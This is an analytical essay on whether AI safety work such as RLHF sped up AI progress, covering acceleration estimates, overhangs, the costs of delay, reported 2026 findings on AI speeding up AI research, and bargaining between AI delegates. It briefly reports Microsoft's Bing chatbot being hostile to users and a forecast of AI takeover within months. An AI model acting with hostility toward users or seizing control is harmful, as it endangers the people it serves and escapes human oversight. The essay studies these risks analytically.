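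If RLHF was coming anyway, we should ask what developing it early achieved. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, remembered people defending RLHF by saying it probably wouldn't happen without them. Christiano denied ever thinking this and said the benefit was an earlier start on the next problem. But he also acknowledged a serious weakness in this argument, which is that most of the follow-up work didn't go well on models of GPT-3's generation and began to succeed only later. He had expected methods such as debate between AI systems to become interesting on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Researchers could have worked on something else and waited for others to develop RLHF. The early start therefore improved safety less than Christiano had hoped, which matters as much to the counterfactual test as any acceleration.

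### From a few days to two years

The published guesses about how much RLHF accelerated AI range from a few days to two years, but they measure different things.

| Who made the guess | What the guess removes from history | What would have come later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Christiano's own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | Powerful AI | 1–4 weeks |
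| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | Powerful AI | 8–16 weeks |
| Dafoe | All investment in AI safety and alignment | A solution to the problem that RLHF solved | Two years |

For the lowest figure, Christiano guessed that this work was among the hundred largest individual contributions to AI progress in those years, but not the ten largest, and that it sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. A speedup of 0.3% over four years amounts to a little over four days. Christiano called these wild guesses, and they rest almost entirely on the ranking. They also cover only one person, though several teams at OpenAI contributed to RLHF.

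Habryka started instead from the success of ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later, faster growth than any earlier consumer application. Habryka thought it had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano at first found this figure totally unreasonable, because many other things affected investment, including GPT-3, GPT-4, better chips and the existence of OpenAI itself. If each were credited with a similar amount, the total would far exceed the actual investment.

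Habryka estimated that total investment in AI in 2023, including large technology companies' internal spending, might be $200–500 billion. Habryka guessed that this could vary by about half from year to year and that successful products accounted for about half of the variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of that amount to have added $10 billion, and Habryka thought this plausible for the biggest AI product in years.

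On this broad definition of investment, Christiano accepted the $10 billion, which was only 2–5% of the total. He also corrected the earlier objection about credits in Habryka's favour. When causes are independent, the variances of their effects add, not the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

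After this, the two disagreed mainly about the effect of the money. If progress were proportional to spending, 2–5% more for one year would add one to two and a half weeks of progress. Christiano estimated that a single year's increase would add less than a week, which makes sense if extra money brings diminishing returns. An increase in total investment might be worth one or two weeks. Overall, Christiano thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks.

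Habryka thought this money would speed up progress three to five times as much as the average dollar, because more of it would go directly towards building powerful general systems. That multiplier turns Christiano's one or two weeks into three to ten. Habryka then raised the estimate to 8–16 weeks, because there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and because Habryka expected the first wave of investment to bring in more. Habryka admitted that the multiplier was a guess, and most of the gap between Christiano's estimate and the final one depends on it and on the unlikely but extreme cases.

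### How much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF?

Both ranges estimate the effect of ChatGPT, which might have succeeded without RLHF. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of the product's impact, or at least 4–8 of the 8–16 weeks, because it seemed to be the only substantial difference from GPT-3. Christiano thought that a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. If RLHF deserves, say, only a tenth of the credit, Christiano's 1–4 weeks become about 0.7–2.8 days.

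Christiano pointed out that ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in other ways. OpenAI had designed it for ordinary users to talk to directly and made it very easy to try, while GPT-3 was mainly a tool for software developers. The underlying model was also much better, and the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. Comparisons between two of OpenAI's earlier models, one with supervised tuning and one with RLHF, showed a real but modest difference.

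Those comparisons measured typical answers. A company releasing a chatbot to millions of people also has to worry about its worst answers, and RLHF may help more with these. Habryka found support for this in the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023, which was hostile to some users. An outside commentator had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next best method had produced something no company could sell. Another participant replied that Microsoft had probably just done the supervised training badly, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. One product can't settle the question, especially when how it was trained is a guess, but Habryka's distinction between average and worst answers is a good reason to distrust claims that imitation would have done just as well.

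They also disagreed about who would have developed RLHF otherwise. Christiano was confident that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, would have developed it or found something equally good. Habryka didn't accept Schulman as an independent replacement, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if colleagues had argued strongly that it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka added that no lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, where many of the staff had come from OpenAI.

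This objection matters for the test in general, because a replacement counts only if that person would have gone ahead despite whatever made the original researchers stop. If they stopped because of an argument that would also have persuaded their colleagues, the colleagues wouldn't have replaced them. However, Habryka's evidence doesn't show that commercial laboratories would have ignored RLHF for long. They had less reason to develop it while OpenAI was publishing the results, and less reason to want it before chatbots became a large business.

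### Why a product's date is different from the date of powerful AI

Dafoe's estimate of two years and the estimates of days and weeks can all be right. Dafoe was imagining a world with no investment in AI safety, in which the market eventually demands a solution to the problem and other researchers find one. While they worked on it, chips would have kept improving and developers would have kept training larger models. Only progress that depended on having a good assistant would have slowed.

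If good assistants had arrived two years late, and the field had progressed 5% more slowly during those 104 weeks for lack of them, powerful AI would have come roughly five weeks later. A one-week delay would require a slowdown of about 1%, and a 16-week delay would require about 15%. The underlying disagreement is therefore about how much the rest of the field depended on RLHF and the products it made possible.

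That depends partly on what attracts investors. If money and people arrive as quickly as they can once a product has caused excitement, releasing the product three months earlier brings everything that follows forward by up to three months. If investors instead respond to how impressive the best available system is, holding back ChatGPT would have made little difference, as long as GPT-4 had still appeared in March 2023 and been just as good. The truth probably lies between these cases, since revenue depends both on what a system can do and on how long companies have had to start using it.

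It also helps to ask whether an event would have happened anyway before powerful AI arrived. For example, Christiano thought GPT-4 would have shown the public what language models could do if ChatGPT hadn't. Bringing a sequence of such events forward by three months normally brings its end forward by at most that much. The shift can be larger only if the early event causes something that wouldn't otherwise have happened, such as a company joining the race for good. Habryka had this worry about Google and Microsoft.

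An effect on timing can also shrink over time. In the discussion under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, Christiano suggested that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring powerful AI forward by only about six months, because developers would otherwise have made the neglected improvements quickly later on (an "overhang").

### Research markets are inefficient

Conjecture had another objection to the claim that others would soon have done the same work. It argued that markets are efficient only when many well-informed people compete hard. Few researchers work at the frontier of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they faced little commercial pressure, so an idea that seemed obvious to one group could go unused by the others for years.

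Conjecture's example was chain-of-thought prompting, which means telling a model to "think step by step". Conjecture said that a small group around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's models, knew about the trick several years before it became common, and that laboratories began to train models on it once it was public. Christiano disagreed with this history. He said that people at the laboratories had often discussed the idea, which is a natural one to try on mathematics problems, and that it became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it. He thought the delay had almost no effect on the overall pace of progress, and asked what training on chains of thought had achieved so far.

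Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, leading developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, and these models are much better at mathematics and programming. So Conjecture was right that the idea was valuable. But it had been public for more than two years when o1 appeared, which suggests that developers also needed better models and training methods. Publishing the idea a few years earlier would therefore probably have brought o1 forward by much less than that.

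RLHF may be a better example for Conjecture's case. Habryka recalled that, in earlier conversations, one argument for thinking RLHF harmless was that commercial researchers weren't working on it, as they would have been if the lack of it were holding back sales. ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF, then became the most successful AI product yet. Even if RLHF deserves only part of the credit, this is a reason not to infer that an idea has little commercial value because companies are ignoring it.

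These examples reflect a broader disagreement about how technology develops. Christiano believed underlying conditions matter most and that Habryka gave too much weight to chance events. Conjecture's view was closer to Habryka's. It thought even the focus on large language models was partly an accident, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 had made it fashionable to train ever bigger models. Dafoe, who studied the question as an academic, thinks people probably exaggerate how far technology depends on which path was taken first, because competition eventually forces everyone towards what works.

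In Dafoe's main historical case, "eventually" took some 200 years. Japan gave up firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns and could do without them because distance and the sea protected it from competitors. When American steamships arrived with their cannon in 1853, Japan had to change course, and it modernised within a few decades. The counterfactual shift of a research project should likewise be longer where competition is weak. In 2017 few companies were trying to sell language models, so a two-year delay in developing RLHF is believable. Many well-funded companies now compete for the same customers, so a method that obviously improved their products would probably be discovered much sooner.

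### Many small shifts can add up

Conjecture also warned that if every safety researcher dismisses the acceleration as too small to matter, the total may be large. A similar argument comes up in debates about harmful jobs. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that if an altruist turns down a job on Wall Street, somebody else will take it, so it is better to accept the job and donate much of the salary. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog objects that the people who worked in mortgage securitisation, the business of bundling home loans into investments, together did so much damage that they could not undo it by giving away all the money they had ever made from it, even though each of them may have been replaceable.

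Adding up individual shifts can even give the wrong total. Suppose two safety teams are about to publish the same method in the same month, and no commercial laboratory would find it for another two years. If either team stops, the other still publishes, so each team's shift is zero. But if both stop, the method arrives two years later, so their combined shift is two years. It therefore matters a great deal whether a team's likely replacements are commercial researchers or other people in AI safety. This is also one reason why Dafoe's figure for removing all safety research from history is so much larger than Christiano's few days for removing one person's work.

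Christiano replied by estimating the total directly in the discussion under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, guessing that 1–10% of AI researchers work on existential safety, depending on the definition, and that they advance capabilities about a tenth as much as they would if they worked on capabilities directly. Together they would account for 0.1–1% of the speed of progress, or four to 37 days per decade. Christiano noted that many people in AI safety would replace the tenth with something closer to one. Using one would make the total ten times larger, between about five weeks and a year per decade.

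An average like this is less reassuring if a few projects account for most of the acceleration. Most safety papers probably have no noticeable effect on capabilities, while RLHF may have had a larger effect than all the others combined. If so, asking every safety researcher to be a little more careful would achieve less than identifying the next technique like RLHF before anyone develops it. That would be difficult, since Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about RLHF's effect even after ChatGPT had appeared.

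The safety benefits add up just as the harm does. If all safety researchers had avoided RLHF, the world might have had two more years without capable assistants, but also two fewer years of experience with the method's failures. A rule for the whole field should compare the total acceleration with the total safety gained. A researcher deciding alone can use the shift their own work causes, provided colleagues won't follow their example or accept the same argument.

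## What faster progress costs and what the safety gain is worth

Christiano's estimate of how much the whole safety field speeds up AI was the first half of a longer calculation. In the discussion under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, he went on to compare that acceleration with the safety the field produces. The first two of its three inputs are those of the earlier estimate:

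- *A* is the share of AI researchers who work on existential safety (1–10%).
- *B* is how much they advance capabilities, relative to working on them directly (10%).
- *C* is the harm of getting capabilities a month sooner, divided by the good of getting a month further with safety research. He guessed 10.

In a month, safety researchers produce a month of safety progress and bring capabilities forward by *A* × *B* months. Each month of acceleration cancels the benefit of *C* months of safety research, so the externality cancels a fraction *A* × *B* × *C* of the field's benefit. With Christiano's figures, this fraction is 1–10%.

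Christiano thought *B* was the most interesting point of disagreement. Others in AI safety seemed to put it near 1, or near 10 for the best alignment work. With *C* kept at 10, the share of the benefit that the externality cancels is:

| Safety researchers' share of the field (*A*) | *B* = 0.1 | *B* = 1 | *B* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |

Above 100%, safety research does more harm than good. Christiano accepted that externalities would be worth thinking about if *B* were 1, and a major consideration in choosing projects if it were 10. But 10 is hard to believe as an average. If a tenth of all AI researchers each advanced capabilities ten times as much as a full-time capabilities researcher, together they would contribute as much as the entire field would if everyone worked only on capabilities. A figure that high is more believable for a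 rare project such as RLHF.

Christiano thought that even 1–10% was probably too high, because better chips, experience with products and the training of new engineers also bring powerful AI closer. He attributed less than 30% of the total to research, which lowers the range to 0.3–3%. His own estimate was about 1%.

Avoiding the externality by giving up safety topics also slows safety progress. Christiano guessed that giving up 30% of safety topics would be at least two to four times as bad as scaling down all safety work by 30%, because research has diminishing returns and people on the same topic get in each other's way. Suppose 100 researchers work on ten topics, ten on each, and a topic's output grows with the square root of the number of people on it. Taking three people off every topic lowers total output by 16%. Closing three topics and losing their 30 researchers lowers it by 30%,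 and the loss could be larger if the remaining topics depend on the closed ones. If those 30 researchers move to the other seven topics instead, all 100 produce only as much as 70 spread across all ten.

These figures allow a rough test of a policy of avoiding risky topics. Suppose the riskiest 30% of topics cause all the acceleration, and dropping them loses 30% of the field's benefit. Dropping them is then worthwhile only if *A* × *B* × *C* is above 30%. With Christiano's value for *B*, the product is never that high. If *B* is 1, the product exceeds 30% whenever safety researchers make up more than 3% of the field, which is well within his range for *A*. His conclusion therefore depends on *B* being low, and he offered no measurement of it. Dropping only a few unusually risky projects would lose much less of the benefit and could be right even if the average externality is small.

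### What a lost month contains

*C* deserves as much attention as *B*, since multiplying either by ten has the same effect. It is greater than 1 because safety researchers aren't the only people preparing for powerful AI. If powerful AI arrives a month sooner, people working on computer security, laws and international agreements lose a month too. Christiano's value of 10 implies that safety research is about a tenth of all useful preparation. Before the correction for chips and other causes, the externality would cancel 0.3–3% of the benefit if that share were a third (*C* = 3), and 10–100% if it were a hundredth (*C* = 100).

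He expected *C* to rise. Few people were preparing for AI in the late 2010s, so losing a month then meant losing little useful work, and he thought *C* had been much less than 10. As governments and companies respond to more capable systems, more useful work gets done each month.

The calculation also assumes the safety research works. Christiano suspected that many people who call a project harmful on balance really think it doesn't make AI safer. In that case the project isn't worth doing even with no externality, and arguing about acceleration distracts from the main disagreement.

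### Can more researchers make up for lost years?

A single value for *C* implies that enough extra research can always compensate for lost time. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects this in *A note about differential technological development*. Some work can be done in parallel, so doubling the number of researchers roughly halves the time it takes, but other work is serial because each step needs the result of the one before.

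Soares illustrates this with a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 consist of five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer guarantees failure, even if it also completes all 900 parallel person-years.

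In this model, losing two years to acceleration either makes the serial work fail or has no effect on it. With 40 years left, the work still gets finished, and with 20 years left it would have failed anyway. The loss is fatal only if the default date is between 25 and 27 years away. If every date between 10 and 60 years from now is equally likely, the chance of that is 4%. Raising the chance of catastrophe by four percentage points is still an enormous harm for a typical research project to cause, though much less than making failure certain.

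Soares thinks that studying the behaviour of existing models is mostly parallel work, which many researchers can do at once, while finding the right concepts for understanding minds is mostly serial work, which has to be done in sequence. When people claim two units of alignment progress for every unit of capabilities progress, Soares thinks the alignment progress is usually the parallel kind, and the capabilities progress leaves less time for the serial kind. People often promise that many more talented researchers will work on alignment once dangerous systems are close, but Soares expects them to add researcher-years, not calendar years.

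Christiano disagreed and said that Soares had presented no real evidence or argument for the difference. Commenters on Soares's post raised more specific objections. One pointed out that engineering is much easier to do in parallel than mathematics, as the rapid technological progress of wartime shows. The reply was that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because somebody has to work out how to do it in principle before many engineers can help. This is a good reply if alignment needs a new theory, but another commenter doubted that it does. Rough methods that work on today's models might be enough if those models can help researchers align the next ones, provided the methods always stay ahead of capabilities.

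Capabilities research may also have serial parts. If a safety project contributes only to parallel capabilities work, it may barely change the date of dangerous AI, because that date depends mainly on the serial steps. Soares's argument therefore depends on capabilities research being less serial than alignment research. One commenter thought it was, because developers could reach powerful AI by scaling up existing methods and trying variations.

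More capable models can sometimes also speed up serial work. A commenter gave an example from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers can't make sense of the patterns that individual parts detect in small image networks trained on handwritten digits, but they mostly can in large networks trained on ImageNet. Waiting for someone to build the larger networks was therefore a serial step in safety research. Nothing in the exchange suggests that every further increase in scale is equally useful, so a developer who makes this argument should say what researchers could learn from the next model that they can't learn from the current one.

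### Slower now, more abrupt later

The overhang argument makes acceleration seem less harmful for a different reason. If people hold back a capability that existing technology could support, chips keep improving and the gap between what is possible and what anyone has built grows. When somebody closes that gap, progress is faster and more abrupt than it would have been. Christiano also thought that slower spending now would leave room for a sudden increase later. He would rather the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, presumably because a $10 billion budget is harder to increase tenfold.

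He guesses that a year of apparent progress today brings powerful AI forward by only six months. If so, the world loses a year now and gets half of it back later, which breaks even if a later year is worth twice as much as a year now. More generally, acceleration breaks even when the fraction of lost time that the world gets back, multiplied by the value of later time relative to time now, equals 1.

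Christiano thought later time was much more valuable than earlier time, because researchers could study dangerous behaviour directly and the rest of the world would be paying attention. He thought the world would probably have been better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010. AI might then have reached its early 2023 level by 2018, with the easy improvements already made and further scaling slower. He guessed that acceleration stopped being beneficial around when GPT-3 arrived, and that by 2023 it was probably harmful, though less so than a simple count of lost months would suggest. Conjecture put the turning point slightly earlier, around GPT-2.

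Conjecture objected that there is no clear line between closing an overhang and discovering a new capability. It also argued that nobody has a theory of which capabilities are safe in which models, so each advance made without a solution to alignment is like rolling a die that is increasingly weighted against us. Shah replied that people who make the overhang argument already accept that faster progress leaves less time for safety research, and claim only that a smaller overhang is a benefit to weigh against that loss.

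Another participant described three conditions under which the benefit clearly outweighs the harm. First, somebody must be almost certain to close the overhang eventually. Second, closing it early must not speed up progress beyond that point, so impressive demonstrations must not attract more investment, and having the new capability for longer must not lead people to discover further ones. Third, the overhang must not be the last barrier to dangerous AI.

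The participant imagined a button that produces half of the remaining progress at once, pauses all progress for as long as that half would have taken, and then lets research resume exactly as before. If dangerous AI is ten years away, it still arrives in ten years, but safety researchers get year five's systems now. Pressing this button seems like a good idea. But real research includes no such pause, and ChatGPT's success made investors more eager, so the second condition is the hardest to meet.

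The kind of overhang matters too. Christiano thought that failing to think of RLHF or chain-of-thought prompting was a particularly bad way to slow AI down, since developers could work out such techniques quickly once they cared. A shortage of chip factories takes years to fix, so relieving it early is less likely to be offset by slower progress later. If the concern is that AI will surprise the public, developers can often reduce that risk by publishing what their systems can already do.

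### What delay costs

All these calculations treat earlier AI as a harm. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth speeding up included superintelligence, and some people still think delay is dangerous in itself. Shah mentioned two such arguments, that international politics may get worse and that advanced AI could help with the world's other problems, including other threats to human survival. A commenter in the same discussion thought the world without advanced AI might face more than an 11% chance of catastrophe from war, nuclear terrorism and engineered diseases, and preferred to take the risk with AI.

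Whether a month of delay is worthwhile depends on how much it adds to those risks and how much it reduces the risk from AI. If the 11% is spread evenly over a century, a month of delay adds about 0.01 percentage points of risk. If a year of preparation lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point, a month lowers it by about 0.08 points, which is eight times as much. Delay looks worse if the other dangers are concentrated in the next few years or if preparation achieves very little. But delay adds to the other dangers only if advanced AI would reduce them, and advanced AI might make some of them, such as engineered diseases, more likely.

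Illness and ageing make a stronger case for speed. Roughly 60 million of the world's 8 billion or so people die each year, which is about 0.06% a month. Suppose advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths on arrival, and that only people alive today count. A month of delay then saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk of human extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. That is slightly below the 0.08 in the last example, so even on assumptions this favourable to speed, the answer depends on how useful the month of preparation is. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths in its early years, the threshold falls to 0.006 points. It falls much further for anyone who also counts future generations, because extinction would prevent them from existing.

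*C* should include these benefits, which lower it and would make it negative if a month of delay did more harm than good. Someone who believes delay is harmful on balance should welcome a capabilities externality, but that belief depends on the risk from AI being low or on preparation being nearly useless.

### Do careful developers need to be at the frontier?

Most of the argument so far has been about side effects, but some developers advance capabilities deliberately. They argue that careful people should have the most advanced systems so that they can study dangerous behaviour when it first appears and influence the rest of the industry. They also argue that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for a careful company to build it first.

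Christiano considered this a much bigger issue than the externalities of safety research. In 2023 he thought OpenAI was probably bad for humanity's chances of survival. Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, also brought powerful AI closer, but he thought its effect was much smaller and its claim to be safer than its competitors was more credible. He expected Anthropic's overall effect to be good, though its plan made him so uneasy that he wouldn't have pursued it himself.

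Suppose a careful company has a 20% chance of building the first dangerous system in place of a careless one, and that its care would then lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. On average, the company's presence lowers the risk by two points. If each month of acceleration adds a quarter of a point, the company can bring powerful AI forward by up to eight months before it does more harm than good. These numbers are invented, but a real company would have to estimate all three correctly, and it has a financial interest in the result.

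That interest was one of Conjecture's reasons for demanding overwhelming evidence. Capabilities work attracts money and prestige, so people will find arguments for it faster than arguments against it. A single group can also go ahead without anyone else's agreement, so the most optimistic group sets the pace. Shah doubted that the first point applies to safety researchers, many of whom feel more social pressure to avoid capabilities work. The objection is fair for an academic or a member of a safety team, but weaker for a company that has to raise money from investors.

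Hendrycks and Mazeika reply to the claim that safety research needs capable systems by saying that plenty of others are already building them. That reply also applies here, but it doesn't settle whether safety researchers can access those systems. Outsiders can study released models, but the most advanced ones may stay inside a company for months. Independent evaluators can sometimes get access to them, though on the company's terms.

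The case for Anthropic was stronger when it held back. In the comments on *A note about differential technological development*, Soares criticised the idea that alignment has to wait for an advanced system to study, but he thought a commitment not to advance the public frontier reduced the damage and that Anthropic was doing best on this. By September 2025, Anthropic was selling some of the most capable models in the world, and a critical LessWrong post was titled "Anthropic’s leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists", meaning people who speed up AI while warning about it.

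A year later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, as reported in ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that a few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". More than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported a voluntary slowdown.

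Amodei's call probably received more attention because his company was at the frontier, and the plan was meant to provide this kind of influence. If that influence leads companies to actually slow down, it could offset a good deal of the earlier acceleration. But if every company agrees in public and then waits for the others to act, the only gain is a warning, and none of the acceleration is offset.

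### How the inputs stand in late 2026

The best evidence on the current pace of progress comes from inside Anthropic. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

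The size of the speedup is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. According to Lorica, different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that models trained to reason at length improved two to three times as fast as others on three metrics, but a fourth showed no acceleration. Code output is a poor measure of overall progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code as they did in 2021–2025, yet METR's estimate of overall progress is much closer to a doubling.

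Much of the evidence isn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of what the evaluators had found most informative, saying that these confidential details could help its competitors move faster. Publishing them could therefore have had a capabilities externality, but removing them made the safety finding harder for others to check.

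Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR was more cautious about earlier models in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models.

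These findings affect all three of Christiano's inputs. *A* was a share of researchers, but counting people is less informative when AI systems do a growing part of the work, so the share of computing power and AI labour that developers devote to safety now matters too. *B* could be higher for research that makes AI agents reliable enough to work unsupervised, since a developer can use those agents to build its next model. Stronger competition pushes *B* down, because somebody else would soon find such a useful method.

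The faster pace also changes how much a single discovery moves the date. If capability grows exponentially and the growth rate doubles, a 1% gain in capability brings the threshold forward by half as many days as before. But the time left has also halved, so the gain shortens it by the same fraction. When AI speeds up AI research, the growth rate rises with capability, as in the hyperbolic model, and an early gain brings the threshold forward by more days than a late one.

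*C* has probably risen most. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by November 2026 Christiano was predicting very rapid progress, with a possible takeover by AI systems within 6–12 months, and was calling for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape. If that forecast is even roughly right, the overhang argument loses most of its force, because little time remains for slower progress later to make up for a month lost today. But forecasts differ widely, and Mowshowitz noted that bottlenecks might still appear, although METR had observed none.

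AI help for safety researchers offsets some of this. If AI doubles the speed of both capabilities and safety research, the same amount of safety research gets done before the danger arrives. If it makes safety research only one and a half times as fast, a quarter less gets done. METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, which much of alignment lacks, so the smaller speedup is plausible. Other preparations may gain even less. A government that needs two years to pass a law and staff an agency to enforce it would still need roughly two years, and in that time AI would make what used to be four years of progress.

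## Why cooperative capable systems may be better than uncooperative ones

Laws and treaties take years partly because the people who have to agree to them want different things. AI systems working for those people could make their disputes easier to settle, or much more dangerous. The case for cooperative AI is that this depends partly on how good the systems are at reaching and keeping agreements. It has four premises:

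1. Capable AI systems will act for people, companies and governments whose interests conflict.
2. Conflict between these systems could be very costly, even if each one does exactly what its operator wants.
3. Greater cooperative skill would avert some of that cost.
4. Early work leaves systems more cooperative, at a given level of general capability, than they would otherwise be.

### Obedient systems with rival operators

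Dafoe and colleagues expected that AI agents would often act for particular people while also affecting others. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* adds that people disagree about how others should behave and what the world should be like. Systems that faithfully adopt their users' intentions therefore also take on their users' conflicts with other people.

This might stop being true if one company or country got so far ahead that nobody else's systems could oppose it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how AI could lead to suffering on a vast scale, treats the distribution of power as an open question. Research on international relations complicates the first impression that widely shared power is more dangerous. But before anyone became dominant, rivals would have a strong reason to strike the one pulling ahead. So the premise is very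 likely true of the coming years, even if it is less certain in the long run.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe suggests that the gambles American and Soviet leaders took with nuclear war may have carried more expected harm than the world wars. This is plausible, because a one-in-five chance of a war that kills a billion people is an expected loss of 200 million lives. Failures to cooperate can also be expensive without any fighting. Dafoe and colleagues put the economic damage from COVID-19 in the tens of trillions of dollars, and they attribute part of the world's poor preparation to countries' failure to share costs, information and supplies.

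AI could make such failures happen faster. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs, each following a sensible rule, triggered a sell-off that, by Dafoe's account, wiped out trillions of dollars on paper. Exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades, but armies have no such mechanism. Wiblin worried that a military crisis that once took weeks could play out between AI systems in minutes.

The most serious objection to expecting capable systems to fight each other is that, if fighting is wasteful, they should be able to find a deal that both sides prefer.

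### Two delegates and a prize of 100

Political scientists face the same puzzle about war. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that even if a war's expected benefits exceed its expected losses, both sides would be better off reaching the same outcome without fighting, so explaining the war also requires identifying what stopped them.

Suppose two companies dispute ownership of something worth 100, and each sends an AI delegate that is completely faithful to it. If the delegates fight, each company has an even chance of winning the whole prize and pays 20 whether it wins or loses. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each company. Together they expect 60, and the other 40 is lost to the cost of fighting. Any split that gives both companies more than 30 is better for both than fighting. An even split, for example, gives each company 50, which is 20 more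 than it would expect from a fight.

The delegates may still fight if one of them has private information. In this example, fighting still reduces delegate A's payoff by 20, but it reduces delegate B's by either 5 or 35, with equal probability, and only B knows which. A makes one offer, which B can accept or refuse. If the reduction is 35, B expects 15 from a fight and will accept an offer of 15. If it is 5, B expects 45 and will refuse anything lower. A could offer 45 and be sure of keeping 55. If A offers 15 instead, there is a 50% chance that B accepts and A keeps 85, and a 50% chance that they fight and A expects 30. A's average is then 57.5, so A makes the low offer. A gains 2.5 on average by accepting a 50% chance of a fight that would reduce their combined payoff by 25.

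Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this a risk-return trade-off, since a more generous offer makes peace more likely but leaves less for the side that makes it. To solve the problem, B needs to prove that its costs are low rather than just say so, because it would say the same if they were high.

AI systems may be better than people at providing such proof. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, discusses how two AGIs (artificial general intelligences, or systems that can match people at most tasks) could do this. They could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only what the bargain requires. A country could then prove its military strength without revealing the secret weapon behind it. Dafoe has a similar idea, in which two delegates negotiate in a closed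 box and outsiders learn only what deal they reached, or that they reached none.

If B proved its costs to A, A would offer exactly 45 or 15. B would end up no better off than before, and A would keep all the savings from avoiding the fight. So B has a reason to reveal its costs only if A first agrees to share those savings.

The second cause of fighting is a promise that nobody can enforce. Suppose both sides know all the costs, which are again 20 each, and the prize pays out 20 in the first year and 80 later. A fight now would settle ownership for good, so it is still worth 30 to each side. But B is getting stronger, and in a year it would win a fight 90% of the time. A would then give up everything B demanded, because fighting would cost it 20 for a 10% chance of winning the remaining 80. Since nobody can hold B to a promise to share that 80, A can count on no more than the first year's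 20 if it keeps the peace, and it does better by fighting now.

Both would prefer a deal in which A gets the first 20 and another 30 later. B would promise this, because it leaves B with 50 instead of the 30 it expects from a fight. But a year from now B will have no reason to keep the promise, and A knows it. Powell finds the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, behind preventive wars, surprise attacks and disputes over things that affect later bargaining strength, such as strategic territory. Fast AI progress could cause such shifts between countries. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that private information and, above all, commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

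A prize that can't be divided can also lead to fighting. If one side gets 100 and the other gets nothing, the side with nothing would rather fight, which is worth 30 to it. A coin toss would be worth 50 to each side in advance, but once the coin has landed, the loser does better by fighting. Powell concludes that this is another commitment problem, because a deal exists but the loser can't be relied on to honour it. The winner could also keep the prize and pay the loser 40. Fearon thought that few disputes are truly indivisible, partly because such payments are usually possible. They are harder to arrange in disputes over a holy site or over which prince should take the Spanish throne.

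### When both sides want a fair deal

Even if the delegates know everything about each other and can make unbreakable promises, they still have to agree on how to divide the 40 units they save by not fighting. Suppose each can bind itself to accept no less than 60 before it knows whether the other has done the same. If only one does, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If neither does, they get 50 each. If both do, their demands add up to 120, so they fight and get 30 each.

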